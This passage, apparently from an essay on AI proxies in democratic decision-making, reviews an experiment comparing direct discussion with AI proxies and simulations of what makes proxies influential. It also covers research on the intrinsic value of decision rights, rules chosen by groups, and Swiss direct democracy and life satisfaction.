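Anthis and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 746 Americans from a survey website, using quotas to match the population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person went through three procedures in random order. Each procedure dealt with a different subject in AI policy and divided a budget among four priorities. For AI in schools, the priorities were giving every student AI tools, restricting AI so that students learn on their own, protecting students from harm, and teaching them how AI works.

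- **Direct discussion:** The participant argued in a group chat with four AI agents playing other people, while a further agent drafted the budget and revised it after each round.
- **Proxy:** An agent interviewed the participant, then spoke for her in the same kind of chat.
- **Single AI:** The drafting agent interviewed the participant and four simulated people, then wrote the budget by itself.

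Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10, and the averages were 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the proxy and 6.1 for the single AI. They also answered questions about fairness, such as whether they had influenced the outcome and whether the process was free of bias. On these questions, direct discussion and the proxy did not differ significantly, and both scored higher than the single AI.

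Anthis and colleagues summarize this by saying that proxies closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches only one of their three measures of satisfaction, a questionnaire participants filled in after each procedure. Proxies closed less of the gap on the other two. The table gives each procedure's lead over the single AI in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's ratings vary.

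| Measure | Lead of direct discussion | Lead of the proxy | Share recovered by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings while the procedure was under way | 0.20 | 0.08 | about 40 percent |
| Final comparison of all three, from 1 to 10 | 0.57 | 0.33 | about 58 percent |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each procedure | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68 percent |
| Fairness questionnaire after each procedure | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82 percent |

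People thought the proxy was about as fair as speaking for themselves but liked it less. Errors in representing their views seem to explain little of this difference. Participants generally said that their agents had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. When Anthis and colleagues adjusted for these answers, almost all of the gap in satisfaction remained, and nothing else they measured seemed to explain it.

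This is the best evidence so far that people like speaking for themselves regardless of whether a proxy would get their views right, but the gap could have other causes. Taking part in a chat is probably more interesting than watching one. Participants may also have felt that they could steer the budget by speaking, which would mean they wanted to influence the result. And they judged accuracy by their own impressions, after a short interview on a subject many of them had probably never thought about.

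The phrase "speaking for themselves" also needs care, because no participant spoke to another person. In the direct discussion, participants could persuade only four language models and a drafting program. Arendt valued appearing before other people, and Lafont thinks citizens owe their justifications to one another, so the experiment did not offer what either of them thinks a proxy takes away. Anthis and colleagues did ask participants to compare their proxy with a discussion among humans that they had not experienced, and opinion was evenly split.

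The proxy condition also kept participants more involved than real delegation would. They rated it while the discussion was going on, and their comments show that they followed it. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Another complained of having no agency after such a short interview. A citizen who is asleep when her proxy argues about lead pipes would have neither complaint, since she would not know what had happened. The experiment can't show whether she would be more satisfied than these participants because the proxy took none of her time, or less satisfied because she woke up to a decision.

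Some participants preferred having a proxy, saying that it kept the discussion agreeable or that they had found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when they spoke for themselves. Participants were more favourable to their agent, relative to direct discussion, if they thought of it as more humanlike or if it was less cooperative and so pushed harder for what they wanted.

In a real meeting, people may not treat a proxy as they would treat its principal. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reviews earlier research finding that fairness, trust and cooperation can decline when a model makes someone's decisions for them. A citizen who sends a proxy might therefore get a worse deal than if she had made the same offers herself, though people may respond more favourably once they understand that a human benefits from what the agent earns.

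### Agents that get more than their share

Anthis and colleagues also ran two experiments without human participants, in which language models played both the people and their proxies. In the first, groups of five proxies wrote rules for swarms of AI agents in 1,000 simulated discussions. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest point allowed. The simulated people then found the one rule they had most wanted in their own group's policy 90 percent of the time, and in the policy of a group where they had no proxy 69 percent of the time. Most of them would therefore have got their rule without a proxy.

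Dividing a budget is a harder test, because more money for one priority means less for another. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied at random how each proxy argued, then measured how close the group's final budget came to what its principal had wanted. If *p* is the principal's percentage for a priority and *g* is the group's, then

similarity = 100 − ½ × the sum of |*p* − *g*| over the four priorities.

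Suppose a principal wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. Budgets with nothing in common score 0.

Proxies had more influence on the budget when their principals told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state their preferences in numbers. Proxies that spoke later in each round also had more influence. Telling a proxy to use logic instead of stories and emotional appeals made no difference. Proxies running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the four models from other companies, and proxies on Mistral Large had less.

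Anthis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with five Gemini models, which shows how large these effects can be.

| What changed | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| The least cooperative setting instead of the most | about 3.1 |
| Preferences stated in numbers | about 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | about 1.8 |
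| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | about 1.3 |

These differences are substantial compared with the effect of having a proxy at all. On average, the budget reached by a principal's own group had a similarity of 75.0, while other groups' budgets on the same subject scored 68.8, so having a proxy in the discussion was worth 6.2 points. If the effects add together, a principal who asked her proxy to be stubborn and write long messages full of numbers would gain about 9 points over one who asked for the opposite, so how a person instructed her proxy could matter more than whether she had one.

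This matters for political equality. Every proxy sent one message per round, so each had an equal turn but not equal influence. If proxies end by casting votes that anyone can count, each citizen still has one vote, even if more forceful proxies shaped the proposal. In this experiment, however, a drafting agent turned the discussion into a budget without a vote, so quiet proxies never counted for as much as talkative ones.

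If everybody asked for long, stubborn messages, the advantage would largely disappear, but discussion would presumably get worse. People would have a reason to ask for such messages, and the human participants already tended to like proxies that fought for them. Exaggeration is less of a worry, because proxies that overstated their principals' preferences did no better than accurate ones, and in the main experiment they did worse.

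A platform could shuffle the speaking order and limit the length of messages. It could also require every proxy to run on the same model, which would stop richer citizens from buying influence but give one provider power over everybody. Anthis and colleagues suggest a "speaking budget", in which each proxy gets a fixed number of turns and chooses when to use them, though they haven't tested it. These simulations used invented people, so the figures might differ for real ones.

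### Paying to keep a decision

People who keep a decision for themselves often do so because they believe they will decide better than anyone else. An experimenter has to remove that motive to find out whether they also value deciding for its own sake.

Suppose someone can either make a choice herself, with a 50 percent chance of winning $20, or let another person make it, with a 60 percent chance. If she keeps the choice, she gives up $2 on average. She may just be bad at judging odds, so the experimenter also offers her the two chances as plain lotteries, with no choice attached to either. If she now takes the 60 percent chance, she understood the odds and gave up the $2 to be the one who decided.

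Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for measuring how much people value decision rights apart from the benefits that control brings. The large majority of their subjects valued these rights for their own sake. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports similar results from France and Japan, and tests three possible reasons: wanting to be independent of other people, wanting power, and wanting to rely on oneself. Only the wish for self-reliance had a significant effect in either country.

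That result matters for AI proxies. If people mainly disliked being at another person's mercy, replacing a human delegate with software might satisfy them, at least if nobody could tamper with it. But if they like doing things themselves, it makes no difference whether a person or a program acts for them. A citizen with this preference might reasonably keep her vote even if her proxy would use it slightly better.

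These experiments differ greatly from politics, though. A laboratory participant who keeps a decision usually settles the matter, while a voter casts one vote among a million. People may care much more about controlling their own affairs than about having a tiny share of control over everybody's. Very few of the investors in Vanguard's pilot used the option to choose how their fund voted, which suggests that people don't always value a right to decide enough to spend a few minutes using it.

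### Rules that people chose

People may also treat a rule differently when they have chosen it as a group. Outside the laboratory, for example, farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they drew up themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. But farmers who can agree on rules may be more cooperative to begin with. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman designed an experiment to avoid this problem.

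Participants in groups of four played a game in pairs, with a new random partner from the group each round. Both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and earned points that they could exchange for money. After ten rounds, everyone voted on whether to introduce a fine for defecting against someone who cooperated.

| A player's choice | Points if the other cooperates | Points if the other defects |
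|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does. With the fine, she earns 2 points more by cooperating than by defecting if the other player cooperates, but 30 points less if the other player defects. To earn the most, she should cooperate only if she thinks the chance that the other player will cooperate is above 30 in 32, or about 94 percent. So the fine works only if players trust one another to respond to it.

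After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it didn't count them, it also decided at random whether to introduce the fine. Everyone learned whether there was a fine and whether the vote or the computer had decided this. Dal Bó and colleagues could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, and differed only in whether their group or the computer had chosen it. They found that the fine increased cooperation 40 percent more when the group had chosen it. If an imposed fine raised cooperation by 10 percentage points, for example, a chosen one would raise it by 14. They also ruled out that people cooperated more only because they learned something about the others from the result of the vote.

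Participants in both conditions voted, but the votes decided the matter in only one of them. The experiment therefore shows the effect of having a vote that counts, rather than the effect of casting one. A citizen whose proxy votes for her has a vote that counts. She might respond to a water charge that her side won much as these participants responded to their fine, or the effect might depend on remembering that she had voted for it herself. No one in the experiment had a proxy, so either is possible.

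Later work by two of the same researchers suggests the effect may be less general. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) used a different method to account for differences between people who choose a rule and people who don't. They confirmed the effect in the 2010 data, but found no such effect in a new experiment where participants had to put in real effort instead of choosing between two options.

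Even where taking part makes people more cooperative, that cooperation is a result, so it isn't evidence that taking part has value apart from its results. If people pay a water charge more willingly because they voted for it themselves, a state that switched to proxies might have more unpaid bills, which would be a practical drawback.

### Swiss happiness

The best-known attempt to measure the value of political participation itself comes from Switzerland, whose 26 cantons (states) give their citizens different rights to vote on laws. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2004) used interviews conducted between 1992 and 1994 with more than 6,000 residents, who rated their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton's participation rights from 1 to 6, based on such things as how many signatures citizens need to put a law to a vote.

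People in Swiss cantons with stronger participation rights were more satisfied, but the reason might be better laws rather than participation itself. Frey and Stutzer separated the two explanations by comparing citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same laws but can't vote. Citizens were more satisfied than foreigners everywhere, by 0.55 points in cantons with weak participation rights and 0.80 points in cantons with strong ones. Frey and Stutzer attributed the additional 0.25 points to what they call procedural utility, the benefit people get from how decisions are made.

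The pattern held when Frey and Stutzer allowed for income, health, education, language and other differences. Each additional point on the index was associated with an increase of 3.3 percentage points in the share of citizens who were completely satisfied with their lives. The increase was 2.3 points smaller among foreigners, so they concluded that about two-thirds of the benefit came from the process. The difference in procedural utility between Geneva, which had the weakest rights, and Basel Land, which had the strongest, was about 9 percentage points, larger than the 6.5-point gap between the top and bottom income groups.

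Frey and Stutzer then looked at whether people took part. Citizens were no more satisfied in cantons with high turnout. Among cantons with equally strong rights, citizens were, if anything, less satisfied in those that held more ballots. Frey and Stutzer suggest that frequent ballots may be a sign of conflict. They conclude that citizens benefit from having the right to take part, and that a person may value this right even if she rarely or never uses it.

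If that is correct, it supports the case for proxies, because a citizen who can overrule her proxy keeps all her rights, and leaving the vote on the pipes to software is one way of using them. But the turnout figures were averages for whole cantons, so they can't show whether the people who voted gained anything by it. As Frey and Stutzer acknowledge, people who enjoy voting may vote while others stay home, in which case both groups could be equally satisfied even though the voters would be unhappy if they couldn't vote.

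Their method also assumes that cantons with stronger rights treat foreigners no worse than other cantons do, and that foreigners gain nothing from living among people who have those rights. The main dispute, however, is about culture. The cantons with the strongest participation rights are mostly German-speaking, while the French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have weaker ones, so it is hard to tell whether people are happier because of their rights or because of something else associated with their language.

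Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (*Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, 2008) repeated the analysis with a different Swiss survey and controlled carefully for language and religion. They found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction, and none within any language group. Frey and Stutzer had also controlled for the canton's language, so that control does not fully explain the disagreement. With only 26 cantons to compare, the answer seems to depend a good deal on the survey and the method.

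Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, used a third survey, from 2006. They objected that earlier researchers had not properly accounted for similarities among people in the same canton, which makes the effect of a canton's institutions look larger than it is. They found no substantive effect of direct democracy on happiness. They found some evidence that people were more satisfied with how democracy works in cantons that held more ballots, while the strength of people's formal rights mattered less. Frey and Stutzer had found nearly the reverse for happiness.

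Proxies might seem to be a threat if using democratic rights matters more than having them. The most important question for proxies is therefore whether it matters that citizens decide for themselves. The Swiss studies can't answer it, because none of them separates a citizen who decides for herself from one who has the same rights and lets someone else use them. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, for example, counted how often a canton held ballots and not who voted in them, so a canton that held a ballot every week would score very high even if proxies cast nearly all the votes.

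Direct democracy may also matter more to some people than to others. *Satisfaction With Democracy*, which covers several systems of representation, concludes that direct democracy doesn't generally make people more satisfied but narrows the gap in satisfaction between supporters of the parties that won the last election and supporters of those that lost. This fits Pettit's concern with how people can reasonably feel when they lose. A ballot on a particular law gives a citizen whose party is out of power another chance to win. A proxy could use that chance for her, provided she noticed she had it.

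### What people learn

Mill and Pateman thought that people learn to govern themselves by taking part, and there is some evidence for this. There is much research on what Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter call the educative effects of direct democracy, meaning gains in political information, knowledge and interest. They cite Feld and Kirchgässner, who found that Swiss citizens with more direct democracy are better informed than those with less. This is probably because people need information to decide how to vote and to keep up in conversations about the vote, and campaigns supply the arguments on each side.

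These comparisons may overstate the effect, since well-informed citizens may be more likely to demand votes. More importantly, they compare places that hold many votes with places that hold few, whereas proxies would keep the votes but remove voters' reason to prepare for them. The number of ballots could then rise while people learned less. A proper test would give proxies to a random half of a group of voters for a year or two, then ask the whole group what they knew about the laws that had passed.

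Anthis and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence about the short term. They asked participants to divide the budget themselves before and after each procedure. Participants changed their allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking for themselves and by 13.9 after a proxy spoke for them. The difference is statistically significant, but the change after a proxy spoke was still about 90 percent as large.

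That doesn't mean they learned 90 percent as much. The study didn't test knowledge, and a person may change her allocation because she has understood something, because she has seen someone else's numbers, or because people often answer the same question differently the second time. What the people with proxies learned came from watching the discussion, which a citizen who leaves her proxy unsupervised wouldn't do.

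The change in people's views also creates a problem for the proxies. Each proxy worked from an interview the participant gave before the discussion. If the change of 13.9 points reflects a real change of mind, even a proxy that faithfully repeated her original view would have ended up defending a budget she had moved away from. In the experiment she was there to notice, but Anthis and colleagues list the principal's absence as one of the risks of proxies, because she can't reconsider her beliefs if she isn't there.

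### What people say they want

The 2021 IE University survey about replacing politicians with AI predates the language models that would now do the job, so its respondents were presumably imagining something different. The participants in the 2026 experiment had at least used a proxy before giving their opinion. They were excited that AI agents could handle technical discussions for them, argue better than they could, and help them contribute to more policies than they had time for. They worried most about manipulation, then bias, then a loss of diversity in the views discussed. Eighty percent were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the process. Most preferred to speak for themselves, but nearly all the work of government would be impossible if everybody had to discuss it in person. Participants weren't asked to choose between a proxy and having no say.

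People who use survey websites are probably more comfortable with software than most. In this sample, people who used AI more, people who viewed it more favorably, and conservatives were all more satisfied with every procedure, including direct discussion with AI agents. The results might be different among people who rarely go online, who would also have the most trouble setting up a proxy and checking on it.

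Even apart from AI, political scientists disagree about how much people want to take part in politics. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, as reported by Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, found that most Americans don't care about politics and don't want a more direct say in it, but do care whether the process is fair. Neblo and colleagues, cited by Anthis and colleagues, found that more people are willing to deliberate than researchers usually assume, and that dissatisfaction with ordinary politics draws them to it. Both findings could be right, since a person may not want to follow 300 measures a year but still come to a discussion of the pipes in her own street if invited.

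### Enjoyment, fairness and value

These studies measure different things that are easy to confuse. A citizen may enjoy taking part in a decision, accept as fair a decision she had no part in, and still be wrong about whether taking part is valuable.

Of the reasons taking part might matter, enjoyment is the easiest to measure and the least relevant. Many people don't enjoy jury service, but few would conclude that a society should replace juries with something more enjoyable. Frey and Stutzer point out that taking part can also make people less happy, because it is tiring and forces them to make up their minds. If the case for taking part rested on enjoyment, a citizen who hates meetings would lose nothing by sending a proxy to all of them. Mill would say that she had lost a great deal, because he thought she needed the education that comes from taking part.

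Whether people accept a procedure as fair matters more, because people who have to obey the result need some reason to go along with it. But they can judge only what they see. Participants in the human experiment rated the proxy about as fair as direct discussion. In the simulations, a proxy's influence on the budget depended on how long its messages were and which company had made its model, which no participant could have noticed. People might call a procedure fair even though it gives their neighbour more influence, or call it unfair because they lost.

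A survey can show whether people believe taking part is valuable, but not whether they are right. The republican writers whom Pettit follows thought that a slave with a gentle master was still a slave, and learning that he was content would not have changed their minds. People's wishes also adapt to what they are used to. Suppose that after twenty years of voting by proxy, a survey finds that hardly anyone misses casting their own vote. Defenders of proxies could say that citizens had lost nothing they cared about, but Mill could say that people had stopped caring because their own thinking no longer had any effect, which is what he predicted for the subjects of a perfect despot. The finding fits both explanations, and further survey questions would not show which was right.

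Surveys and experiments can still weaken arguments that include a factual claim. Lechterman describes the view that people could reasonably feel alienated from laws that no one had made, however good the laws were. If people with proxies did not feel alienated, supporters of that view would have to make the harder case that citizens can be alienated without feeling it. A version of the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues could also test the prediction that citizens won't respect laws made through proxies.

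When a person sends a proxy, her neighbours have fewer people to argue with. A survey of people's preferences therefore can't settle whether taking part matters, even if each person is the best judge of how much it is worth to her. If a survey accurately found that 70 percent of people preferred proxies, it still wouldn't show what they owed to the rest.
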